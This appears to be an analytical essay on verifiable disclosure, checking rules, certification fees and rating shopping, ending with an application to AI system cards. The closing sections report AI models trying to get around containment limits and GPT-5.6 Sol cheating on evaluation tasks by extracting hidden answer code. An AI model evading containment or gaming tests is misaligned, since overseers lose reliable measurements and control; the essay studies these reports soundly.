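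A harsher version gives the sender a stronger reason to be honest. The sender states both scores, the receiver uses the same odds to choose which one to check, and if she catches a lie she treats both scores as zero. Suppose a sender with (0.8, 0.2) claims (0.8, 0.8), so the receiver is equally likely to check either score. The sender gets 1.6 if she checks the first and nothing if she checks the second. The average is 0.8, less than the 1 the sender would get by telling the truth. A risk-averse sender would like the gamble even less.

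The method works for any number of dimensions if the sender's payoff is a sum of separate parts. The receiver checks each dimension with a probability equal to its share of the total, so a single check can reveal ten scores. Carroll and Egorov show that no other probabilities work, and that the receiver doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed. The relationships between scores that can make cheap talk fail are therefore not a problem for this method.

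The receiver does need to know what the sender wants. Suppose the developer gains twice as much from the first score as from the second, so its payoff is 2x + y. A developer with scores (0.8, 0.2) should then name 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89, and the receiver should interpret that answer accordingly. If she still uses the original method, the developer gets 1.8 by honestly naming 0.8 but 1.82 by naming 0.82.

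### When the weakest dimension decides

How the dimensions combine in the sender's payoff determines whether one check is enough. Write V(x, y) for what the sender gets when the receiver believes its scores are x and y, with V(0, 0) = 0. A sender with scores of (x, 0) could claim (x, y), and it would pass if the receiver checked the first score. To deter this, the chance of checking the first score, p, must satisfy

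p · V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0).

To deter a sender with (0, y) from making the same claim, p must also satisfy

(1 − p) · V(x, y) ≤ V(0, y).

Adding the two conditions gives V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y). Carroll and Egorov prove that, with two dimensions, the receiver can learn everything if and only if this inequality holds for all pairs of scores. The inequality always holds for submodular payoffs but always fails for strictly supermodular ones, where high scores reinforce each other. They also prove both results for more than two dimensions.

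| Sender's payoff | V(1, 1) | V(1, 0) + V(0, 1) | Can one check reveal everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, x + y | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Better score, max(x, y) | 1 | 2 | Yes, if she always checks the higher claim |
| Product, xy | 1 | 0 | No |
| Weaker score, min(x, y) | 1 | 0 | No |

The last row describes a system that is only as safe as its weakest safeguard. A sender with scores of (1, 0) gets nothing by telling the truth. If it claims (1, 1), it gets 1 whenever the receiver checks the first score, so she must never check the first score after this claim. A sender with (0, 1) making the same claim would pass whenever she checked the second score, so she must never check that one either. But she has to check one of them, because any sender could get away with a claim she never checks.

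A regulator who wants to license only developers with two working safeguards has the same problem. Suppose each safeguard works with probability 0.9, independently of the other. If she licenses everyone, she is wrong 19% of the time. Checking one safeguard reduces this to 9%, and Glazer and Rubinstein's argument about groups of three senders shows that no rule can do better. Neither developers' claims nor a random choice of which safeguard to check would help her, so she can check the first one every time.

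The problem gets worse as the number of required safeguards grows. If a licence requires ten safeguards, a developer that lacks one can claim all ten, and a single random check will miss the gap nine times out of ten.

Carroll and Egorov leave open how much a receiver can learn when she can't learn everything. Many licensing decisions are like this. If a developer needs a total score of 1 for its licence, one with (0.8, 0.2) qualifies, but neither score is enough by itself, so V(0.8, 0.2) is 1 while V(0.8, 0) and V(0, 0.2) are both zero.

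### Commitment, accuracy and punishment

These results assume that the receiver follows her announced rule, that her check is accurate and, in some versions, that she can punish a lie severely.

Commitment matters most when the sender has stated every score. If the receiver expects honesty, she already believes the statement and has no reason to check it if checking takes even a little effort. But a sender that expects no check will lie. This problem doesn't arise when the sender names only p, because the receiver can't infer anything about the total from p. She still has to check a score to learn the total, and since either score would reveal it, she is willing to choose between them at random.

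In the yes-or-no setting, dishonest claims give the receiver a reason to keep checking. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two dimensions and a finite number of possible values, the receiver would be willing to follow the best rule without having committed to it. The same is true in the example with three safeguards. Suppose developers choose at random when several pairs of names would serve them equally well. After a developer has named two safeguards and the regulator has found one of them, the chance that the developer deserves a licence is about 73%, so the regulator is willing to grant it. In their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule may require commitment if the receiver has three possible actions.

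Carroll and Egorov assume that a check reveals the score exactly. If the receiver punishes every discrepancy, a small error in the check or in the developer's own tests can make an honest developer look like a liar. Naming p is less fragile, but it magnifies errors in the score that the receiver rarely checks. For the sender with (0.8, 0.2), an error of 0.05 in the first score raises the inferred total from 1 to 1.06, while the same error in the second raises it to 1.25. An earlier version of their paper gives an example in which the receiver still learns the scores almost perfectly when the errors are small.

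The harsh response to a caught lie is also questionable, because a receiver who has just seen a score of 0.8 would have to believe that both scores are zero. Carroll and Egorov suggest that she may slightly doubt the check, or that she may be able to give liars the worst outcome, as an employer does by refusing to hire them.

Some checking rules stop working if the receiver doesn't treat a sender caught lying as worthless. Suppose only the better score matters, and after a claim of (1, 2) the receiver checks one of the two scores at random, with equal probability. A sender with (1, 1) who makes this claim gets 2 if she checks the first score. If she checks the second and treats the sender as worthless, the sender averages 1, the same as for honesty. But if she credits the sender with the 1 she saw, the sender averages 1.5, so it lies. She can prevent this by always checking the score claimed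 to be higher. Carroll and Egorov prove that for every submodular payoff, some rule gets the sender to reveal everything even if the receiver must believe what she sees, but their proof doesn't show how to find that rule.

### Steering the check

A sender may benefit from talk by steering the receiver towards checking the sender's best dimension. Ball and Gao study a buyer who can check one attribute of a product before deciding whether to buy it at a fixed price. Each attribute is either good or bad, and the buyer cannot commit to a checking rule. As in the earlier yes-or-no decisions, the seller's talk would have no influence if the buyer couldn't check anything.

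Suppose the product has two independent attributes, each good with probability 1/2, and its value to the buyer is the number of good attributes. The price is between 0.5 and 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer checks one attribute, and it doesn't matter which. A good result raises the expected value to 1.5, and a bad result lowers it to 0.5. She therefore buys only after a good result, so the probability of a sale is 1/2.

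Now suppose the seller names the better attribute, choosing at random if they are equal. The buyer checks that attribute and buys if it is good. It is bad only if both are bad, so the chance of a sale rises to 3/4. After a good result, the expected value is 4/3 instead of 1.5, because the buyer knows the seller chose the attribute, but this is still above the price. The seller has no reason to name the worse attribute, since that could only make the buyer less likely to buy.

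Both sides gain from the recommendation. It leads to a sale in an extra quarter of cases, and in all of these the product has exactly one good attribute, so it is worth 1.

| Price | Seller's average payoff without talk | With a recommendation | Buyer's average payoff without talk | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
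| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As the price rises, the seller takes more of the gain, and at a price of 1 it takes the whole gain. Above 1, the buyer wants the product only if both attributes are good. Once the seller has told her which one is better, she would rather check the other. But a seller that expected this would call the worse attribute the better one, so the buyer could no longer rely on what it told her. Ball and Gao prove that no other form of talk helps the seller at such prices.

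With more attributes, a vaguer recommendation works at higher prices. In Ball and Gao's numerical example, a product has four attributes, and its value is the number of good ones, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The seller can name the best attribute, or the best two or three without ranking them, and the buyer then randomly picks one of the named attributes to check.

| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Highest price at which this works |
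|---|---|---|
| The best attribute | 80% | 1.67 |
| The best two | 70% | 2.00 |
| The best three | 60% | 2.33 |
| Nothing | 50% | 3.00 |

At a price below 1, the buyer would buy without any recommendation. At a price between 1 and 2.33, at least one of these recommendations helps the seller. Similar equilibria exist when the buyer can check several attributes but not all of them.

Ball and Gao also find a limit on how well any equilibrium can distinguish good products from slightly worse ones. On average, a product with nine good attributes out of ten must sell at least nine tenths as often as one with all ten. A seller with nine can say whatever a seller with ten would say, and the check exposes the seller only if it falls on the bad attribute. A regulator who needs all ten safeguards therefore faces this limit even if she chooses which one to check.

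### Who should choose the check

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested whether receivers benefit from a check and from choosing what to check. In their experiment at the University of Nottingham, 540 students played 30 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the sender saw two cards with random values from 1 to 9 and reported their values to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. Accepting was right if the cards added up to at least 11 in half of the sessions, and at least 9 in the other half. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted, and the receiver earned a point for a correct decision.

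The game had three versions. In one, the receiver saw neither card. In another, she heard the claims and then chose one card to see. In the third, the sender chose which card to show her.

| Share of receivers' decisions that were correct | Good hand is 11 or more | Good hand is 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver saw no card | 52% | 64% |
| Receiver chose the card | 78% | 87% |
| Sender chose the card | 77% | 83% |
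| Theory: ignoring the sender and seeing no card | 56% | 66% |
| Theory: best equilibrium with one card | 81% | 89% |

Receivers clearly did better when they saw one card. When they saw none, some senders admitted to bad hands, but receivers made so little use of these admissions that they did no better than if they had ignored the sender. Who chose the card made no statistically significant difference. But each comparison used only eight groups of players, so the four-percentage-point gap in the second column could still reflect a small real advantage.

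Senders and receivers used the choice differently. These figures are for sessions with a threshold of 11. When senders claimed a good hand and could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. When receivers chose, they checked the higher claim only 65% of the time, and none did so every time. They seem to have been looking for lies. They found a false claim in 30% of their checks, compared with less than 4% when senders chose the card, and rejected 95% of the hands in which they found one.

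When a card could be checked, senders with bad hands told smaller lies, but they didn't tell the truth much more often. They reported truthfully 12% of the time without a check and 19–20% of the time with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share who reported a bad hand as exactly 11 rose from 22% without a check to 42% when the receiver chose the card and 35% when the sender did.

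Receivers made different mistakes depending on who chose the card. In the best equilibrium, receivers accept every hand that contains a card of 7 or higher and reject all others.

| Hand | Accepted when the sender chose | Accepted when the receiver chose |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with a card of 7 or more | 87% | 88% |
| Good, without one | 43% | 69% |
| Bad, with a card of 7 or more | 68% | 44% |
| Bad, without one | 14% | 23% |

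When the sender chose, a single high card often got a bad hand accepted. Receivers who chose for themselves caught more of these hands, but they were too trusting when a low card matched the claim. They accepted more weak hands, both good and bad, and since most weak hands were bad, this cancelled out the gain.

Receivers were right 78% of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculate that a simple rule would have raised this to 85%. Under the rule, receivers check the card with the higher claim and accept only if the sender claimed a good hand, the card matches the claim and its value is at least 7. Checking a card at random and accepting whenever the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched would have given 79%. This fits Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, in which random checks have no advantage when there are two scores and only their sum matters. The experiment did not test cases where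 random checks should help, such as the one with three safeguards.

Burdea and colleagues caution that control over what gets checked may matter more when claims and evidence are more complex. Their receivers knew that there were exactly two cards and how likely each value was. A regulator who doesn't know which tests a developer has run can't choose among all of them, so the developer may still control what she can check.

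## How fees and tests change the evidence that exists

A regulator can check only the tests that a developer has run. In the models so far, those tests are fixed, but a developer chooses which tests to run, often to get a certificate. The certifier's fee and the rules for publishing results therefore affect what the developer learns as well as what it reveals.

### Buying evidence in order to certify it

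In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, the sender initially knows no more about its product than the receiver does. It pays for any test it chooses, and more precise tests cost more. It sees the result privately, then decides whether to pay a third party to certify that result.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects. A test moves the sender's estimate of the quality away from 0.5, and costs 0.2 times the average squared change in that estimate.

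The sender picks a pass-or-fail test. If the pass mark is 0.5, passing products are worth 0.75 on average. The sender could test further and certify some of them at 0.625 and the rest at 0.875, but the average price would still be 0.75, so the extra testing would earn nothing more. The sender also has no reason to distinguish between bad and very bad products, because it won't certify either and the buyer pays the same for both. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that the sender never chooses a test with more than two possible results.

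To find the pass mark t, let c be the certification fee and P the price of an uncertified product. The sender's average payoff is

tP + (1 − t) · ((1 + t)/2 − c) − 0.2 · t(1 − t)/4.

The buyer can't see the pass mark t, so the sender takes P as given when choosing it. In equilibrium, P equals the average quality of the products that fail, t/2. Solving the two conditions gives t = 2.5c − 0.125.

| Fee | Pass mark | Share of senders that certify | Variance left for the buyer | Variance left if senders already knew their quality |
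|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No test | 100% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 0.40 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 0.056 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 | No test | 0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The buyer does best with a fee of zero if senders already know their quality, but a zero fee is as bad for her as a prohibitive one if they must pay to learn it. When certificates are free, a sender can certify whatever estimate it has, and the average price is 0.5 whether or not it has tested anything. The sender therefore has no reason to pay for tests, and it certifies an estimate of 0.5 based on no evidence.

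A fee gives the sender a reason to find out whether its product is worth certifying. At a fee of 0.25, a sender that certified without testing would keep 0.25. With the pass-or-fail test, it pays the fee only half the time and keeps 0.36 on average, after the cost of the test. Fees below 0.05 lead to no testing because the saving would not cover that cost. At fees above 0.45, even a sender with good news would gain too little from a certificate to justify the test.

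The buyer's gain costs senders a lot. Without tests or certificates, the average sender would receive 0.5. At a fee of 0.25, it loses 0.125 to the certifier and 0.0125 to testing.

Making tests cheaper barely makes them more precise. As the cost of testing approaches zero, the pass mark approaches 2c, the same threshold as in the earlier model of costly proof. But the sender still learns only whether its product passes, and with a fee of 0.1, that pass-or-fail result leaves the buyer with a variance of 0.043. If testing were completely free, the sender wouldn't mind learning the exact quality, and the variance could fall to 0.001.

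### Why visible testing can mean no testing

The sender in this model would rather not test at all, and tests only because the buyer can't see whether it has. Suppose the fee is 0.25 and the buyer, expecting no tests, pays 0.5 for uncertified products. A sender could secretly run a test with a pass mark of 0.78, certify the 22% of products that pass, and sell the rest at 0.5 as if they were untested. Its average payoff would rise to 0.52. Buyers who anticipate this pay less for uncertified products, which pushes senders to test more and leaves them worse off.

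If the buyer could see which tests the sender had run, even without seeing the results, a sender that ran none could prove it and collect 0.5. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that every sender would then run no tests. In their model, the receiver therefore never benefits from seeing which tests the sender runs.

This conclusion depends on what the sender stands to gain. If a buyer pays what she estimates the good is worth, the sender receives the same average price however much the sender learns. But if a developer needs a licence that the regulator would refuse on current evidence, the developer is certain to be refused unless it learns more, so it has a reason to test even when the regulator can observe the testing.

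### Tests that often yield no result

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin 2023) studies such a sender. The receiver accepts a project if she expects it to be better than an alternative that only she knows, and the sender always wants her to accept. The sender can design any test for free, but the test produces evidence only with probability q, its reliability. As in the earlier model where the sender may be uninformed, a sender with a bad result can claim to have no evidence.

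When reliability is low, the sender again chooses a pass-or-fail test. It has no use for detail about bad results because it will hide them anyway. Detail about good results would hurt it because the receiver's alternative is most likely to have a middling value. Raising her estimate of a project from 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore much more likely to win her over than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, so the sender does better by giving every passing project the same good grade.

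The pass mark depends on reliability and on whether the receiver can see which test the sender chose. When this choice is hidden, she sees the test only if the sender discloses its result. The table uses the distributions from one of Shishkin's examples, where quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the receiver's alternative is most likely to be near 0.6.

| Reliability of the test | Pass mark if the receiver sees the choice of test | Pass mark if the choice is hidden |
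|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When the choice of test is hidden, the sender takes the receiver's reaction to silence as given. When reliability is low, the receiver excuses silence because most silent senders have no evidence. Failing then does the sender little harm, so it can choose a hard test that makes a pass more impressive. As reliability rises, the receiver becomes more suspicious of silence, and the sender lowers the pass mark to fail less often.

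If the receiver can see where the sender sets the pass mark, a higher mark makes her more suspicious when no result is shown, because she knows the sender is more likely to have failed and hidden it. The sender therefore sets a lower mark than it would in secret. If the test also becomes less reliable, the sender has fewer passes to show, and it lowers the mark further to make up for part of the loss.

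When reliability is above about 72%, the sender switches to a test with more grades, and it no longer matters whether the receiver sees which test the sender chose. At 90%, for example, the test fails everything below 0.24, gives exact scores between 0.24 and 0.35, and passes everything above 0.35. The 0.24 cutoff is the threshold from the model of possible ignorance. In an earlier version of the paper, Shishkin (2019) proves that when the choice of test is public, the sender and the receiver both gain from a more reliable test.

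If the buyer pays her estimate, every free test earns the sender the same amount on average. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study this setting when the buyer can't see which test the sender chose. According to Shishkin, they find that a test can be part of an equilibrium only if it makes the buyer's estimate after silence as low as possible, and that a pass-or-fail test can always do this. With a reliability of 50%, the pass mark must be 0.41, the same threshold as in the model of possible ignorance. At any other pass mark, the buyer would pay more after silence, and the sender could profit by secretly changing the test.

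### Choosing what not to learn

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the sender can certify any result exactly. Escudé varies what the sender can prove and lets the sender learn in secret at no cost. If the sender can prove something better than what the receiver already believes, the receiver learns everything the sender knows, so the sender can influence her only by not learning certain facts.

Suppose a developer's product is safe with probability 1/2, and a regulator licenses it only if she is at least 80% sure that it is safe. If a certifier will attest to any probability, the developer chooses a test that passes every safe product and a quarter of the unsafe ones. A product that passes is then exactly 80% likely to be safe. The developer gets its licence 62.5% of the time, and one licensed product in five is unsafe.

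If the certifier will attest only that a product is certain to be safe, that test becomes useless. The developer does better by finding out whether the product is safe, and gets a licence only when it is. Escudé proves that the best rule for the receiver has this form, in which the sender can prove the best possible news but can't verify any other claim. The rule needs a test that can establish certainty at little cost. If no such test exists, the developer can't prove anything and has no reason to learn whether the product is safe.

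A sender can also manage what he learns by testing again after a good result. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, gives the example of a professor who wants a raise. His research has a 20% chance of being good. The dean gives a small raise if she thinks this chance is at least 40%, and a large one if at least 80%. The professor values a small raise at 1 and a large one at 1.2. He can hide later results, but if he shows a result he must also show all the earlier ones.

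If the dean could see every test the researcher ran, he would choose one that passes all good research and 3/8 of bad research. He would pass half the time, and after a pass the dean would put the chance of good research at 40% and give him the small raise. When testing is private, she can't take this pass at face value, because he would then secretly run a second, conclusive test. With probability 40% it would earn him the large raise, and otherwise he would hide the result and keep the small one, for an average of 1.08 instead of 1.

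The professor can convince the dean only with a first result so good that he has nothing to gain from a second. The best such test passes all good research and 1/16 of bad research. After a pass, the research is 80% likely to be good, and the professor gets the large raise. Lou gives the chance of a pass as 40%, but these pass rates imply 25%. The professor's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the dean sees a stricter test than she would if all testing were public.

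This benefit disappears if the professor can also leave out early failures. A bad piece of research that passes a test 1/16 of the time will pass at least one of ten independent tests 48% of the time. A single pass, shown alone, would then increase the chance that the research is good to only 34%, which isn't enough for any raise. A dean can enforce the requirement to show earlier results only if she has a record of when the professor ran each test.

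### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The certifiers above attest to whatever the sender brings them. A profit-maximising certifier must also decide how much its certificates show. The monopolist in the Bertomeu and Marinovic example could choose only its fee. Lizzeri (1999) lets a monopolist choose both its fee and the content of its certificates, and finds that the monopolist reveals very little.

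The earlier example shows why. Sellers already know their quality, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects. The certifier announces a fee and a rule, and each seller decides whether to pay.

| What the certificate shows | Most profitable fee | Share of sellers that pay | Certifier's revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact quality | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
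| Quality of at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Only that the seller paid | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

With a pass mark of t, certified products are worth (1 + t)/2 on average and the others t/2. The difference is always 0.5, so the certifier can charge 0.5 whatever the mark. A lower mark brings in more customers without lowering the fee, so the certifier earns the most with no mark at all. Every seller then pays 0.5 for a certificate that conveys no information, because the buyer would take its absence as proof of the worst quality. The fee leaves sellers with no profit.

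If some products do more harm than good, a monopoly certifier gains by screening them out, since nobody would knowingly buy them. It still doesn't distinguish adequate products from excellent ones.

The result depends on how buyers interpret a missing certificate. If they expected nobody to buy one and paid 0.5 for uncertified products, an empty certificate wouldn't raise the price and nobody would pay for it. The result also depends on there being only one certifier. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, because a rival can attract the best sellers by offering a certificate that distinguishes them from the others.

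### Shopping for a favourable rating

Competition works less well when the seller can collect several ratings and publish the best. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show that published ratings can then be too high even if every agency is honest and unbiased.

Suppose each agency's rating is equally likely to be too high or too low by an amount e. A seller that sees two ratings and publishes the better one will publish one that is too high three times in four, so published ratings exceed true quality by e/2 on average. More competition makes the problem worse, raising the average excess to 0.75e with three agencies and 0.94e with five.

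Complexity also gives sellers more reason to buy a second rating, because agencies disagree more about complex products. After a low first rating, a second one has an even chance of raising the published figure by 2e, so it is worth e on average. If a rating costs 0.03, buying a second is worthwhile for a complex product with an e of 0.2 but not for a simple one with an e of 0.02.

The inflation raises the price only if buyers don't correct for it. Skreta and Veldkamp assume they don't. A buyer who knew the seller had asked two agencies could subtract e/2, though receivers in the urn experiment made only part of such a correction.

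Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) add agencies that are willing to inflate ratings. An agency earns its fee only if the seller likes the rating enough to buy it, and some investors take ratings at face value. If investors catch the agency inflating, it loses future business. In a simplified version, an inflated rating earns an extra fee of 1 and future business is worth 8. If the product has a 20% chance of failing and exposing the agency, inflating loses it 1.6 on average, which is more than the extra fee, so it stays honest. At a 10% chance, the average loss is only 0.8 and the agency inflates. They therefore predict more inflation in booms, when failures are rarer and more investors are trusting. They also find that having two agencies instead of one can make the market less efficient, because sellers can shop for the better rating.

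The usual reply to these models is that agencies depend on their reputation. Escudé calls reputation the main, though imperfect, reason why rating agencies are credible. In the example above, reputation keeps the agency honest only if failures are common enough and future business is valuable enough. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) find that it does so only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. Reputation also doesn't stop a seller from choosing among honest ratings.

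Another remedy is to publish every rating. In the example with two honest agencies, the average of both ratings is correct, so shopping no longer raises the price. Bolton and colleagues recommend combining this rule with fees that sellers pay before they see the rating, because an agency paid only for favourable ratings would still have a reason to inflate them.

A rule that every rating must be published can still fail in two ways. A seller may first ask agencies for informal opinions, then commission official ratings only from those it expects to be generous. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluators could do the same. The seller may also commission fewer ratings. If buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth and every result becomes public, ratings leave the average price unchanged, so a seller saves money by having none. The rule therefore works better if sellers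 must also obtain at least one rating.

### Effort moves to what is measured

Publishing a result can also change the product. Suppose a developer divides one unit of effort between a public benchmark and safety work that outsiders can't measure. Spending a share e on the benchmark adds √e to the score, and spending the rest on safety work adds √(1 − e) to safety. The product's value is the score plus safety. The developer's skill, which the buyer doesn't know, also raises the score. The developer cares equally about today's price and the product's true value.

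If nobody publishes the score, effort doesn't affect the price, and the developer splits its effort evenly between the benchmark and safety. Leaving skill aside, it gets 0.71 on each and 1.41 in total. If the score is public, each extra point also raises the price by a point, because the buyer attributes it to skill. The developer then maximises 2√e + √(1 − e), where e is the share of effort spent on the benchmark, and chooses e = 80%. The score rises from 0.71 to 0.89, safety falls from 0.71 to 0.45, and the total falls from 1.41 to 1.34.

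The buyer expects this and isn't fooled on average. But the developer can't go back to an even split, because the buyer would then take its lower score as a sign of low skill.

*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* derives the cut in intangible investment mentioned earlier from a model in which a manager's firm is either strong or weak. The manager of a strong firm can make an intangible investment, such as staff training, that raises the firm's long-run value but makes poor earnings more likely. Weak firms always have poor earnings, so the more often the firm's reports reveal its true earnings, the more the manager worries that investing will make the firm look weak.

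For example, suppose a strong firm is worth 3 more than a weak one without any investment, and full investment adds another 1. The manager gives equal weight to the share price and long-run value. He invests fully if reports reveal true earnings no more than 50% of the time. At 75%, he makes 47% of the possible investment, and at 100%, he makes a third.

But disclosure also has a benefit. An outside investor may suddenly need cash and have to sell shares to a trader who knows more about the firm, so she demands a larger stake in advance to cover the expected loss. More revealing reports reduce that loss and therefore the stake she demands. The next table shows the firm's best policy if she might have to sell half of its shares.

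| Gain from full investment | Most disclosure compatible with full investment | Firm's best disclosure level | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Full disclosure is best for the firm in the first row because the firm loses little when the manager neglects the investment. It is also best in the last row because the investment is so valuable that the manager makes it anyway. The firm does better by revealing less only in the middle row. If the investor might have to sell more than 80% of the shares, full disclosure would be best in that row too.

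A firm that wants to reveal less may be unable to keep to that policy. Once the manager sees good earnings, he has a strong incentive to report them clearly, and the usual unraveling leads to full disclosure and low investment. A regulator could help by limiting disclosure, but the right limit differs from firm to firm. In the table, a limit of 50% would help the second firm but needlessly restrict the third.

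The argument applies only to work that outsiders can't verify. If the manager could prove the firm's long-run value, full disclosure would lead to full investment, so one remedy is to measure the neglected task. When that isn't possible, it may be better to weaken the rewards for the measured task. *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013) traces this idea to Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on employees with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure.

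Evidence from company accounts is broadly consistent with the model. A 2007 study by Cheng, Subrahmanyam and Zhang found that firms that give quarterly earnings forecasts spend less on research. But firms choose whether to issue forecasts, and those with fewer research opportunities may be more likely to do so. Changes in the law are more informative because they don't leave that choice to the firm. Ernstberger, Link, Stich and Vogler found that when the European Union required more frequent reporting, firms cut investment, and their operating performance improved in the short term but worsened later. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam found a similar fall in investment when American firms moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports.

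## What AI developers report and leave out

An AI developer that publishes a system card faces most of the choices described so far. It decides which tests to run and which results to show, and it may have an outside evaluator check one part while asking readers to trust the developer on the rest.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers the model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards and conduct. The table sorts the main findings by who could verify them. The last row comes from Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

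| Finding | Status | What limits verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in coding and computer use | Reproducible where the benchmark is public | Outsiders must pay to run the model |
| Slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests than Opus 5 | Roughly reproducible | Outsiders can send their own requests to the public model |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development | Partly tested by an outside evaluator | The underlying measures are internal |
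| Can help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Self-reported | Safeguards on the public model get in the way of the tests |
| At least as strong as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported cyber test | Self-reported | The public service sends most cyber tasks to an older model |
| Low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) | Self-reported | The rating depends on internal evidence |
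| Best score so far on Anthropic's automated audit of model behavior | Self-reported | Anthropic designed and ran the audit |

Outsiders can't easily check the cyber finding because they lack Anthropic's access to the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so a cyber benchmark run through the public service would mostly measure the wrong model. The safeguard has a good purpose, but it turns a result that could have been hard evidence into a soft claim for everyone without special access.

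Any customer can rerun a public benchmark, but the rerun only measures the model that the company is serving that day. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, points out that a company can change the quality of a model it hosts through settings that customers can't see. He argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the claims on its launch page. That overstates the problem for public benchmarks, since customers can at least rerun them.

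The card reports some unflattering findings. Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Such admissions make a sender's other claims believable in Bertomeu and Marinovic's model. But a sender that reports repeatedly may also admit faults to build a reputation, and Anthropic published three system cards between July 24 and September 22. Its admissions are therefore good evidence about the faults themselves but weaker evidence about the rest of the card.

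### What the outside test covered

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

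Anthropic writes that outside testing was consistent with its finding on AI R&D, which is weaker than saying the testing confirmed it. The finding is that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development, and a test designed to detect "dramatic" acceleration could miss a slightly more than twofold speed-up. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

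METR also states explicitly that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. On the launch page, however, Anthropic names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as outside testers just before it describes the model's record score on Anthropic's own alignment audit. A hurried reader could easily assume that METR had assessed alignment too. The certification model has a similar limit, since proof of the hard part gives no information about an independent soft part.

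METR worked without payment, so it did not have a rating agency's incentive to please its customer. Anthropic could still review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

On chemical and biological risk, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. It reports that the two differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reached with some uncertainty in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. If Mythos 5.1 was close to the threshold, a modest difference could matter.

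Anthropic has raised its alignment risk rating, against its own interest. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable general-access model, as very low, and reported nothing new of concern in Opus 5. By September, after disclosing incidents that involved its models, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". A seller has little reason to invent an increase in risk, so this change is easier to believe than a reduction would be.

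Opus 5.5 then got the best audit score yet, but the rating stayed at "low", so the rating evidently doesn't follow from the score. For the rating, the card cites Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which sets out a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely. Readers can examine the argument's logic, but much of the evidence comes from monitoring inside the company.

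Readers also can't interpret some figures without a second one. Help Net Security reports that, in a test of containment boundaries, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 20% of runs to 3% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.03% are both reductions of 85%, but attempts would still be 100 times as common in the first case.

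### Three results from one evaluation

A single test can give a sender several results, although in the selection models they come from several tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it obtained three very different numbers from the same data.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depends on how METR counts the attempts that involved cheating.

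| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

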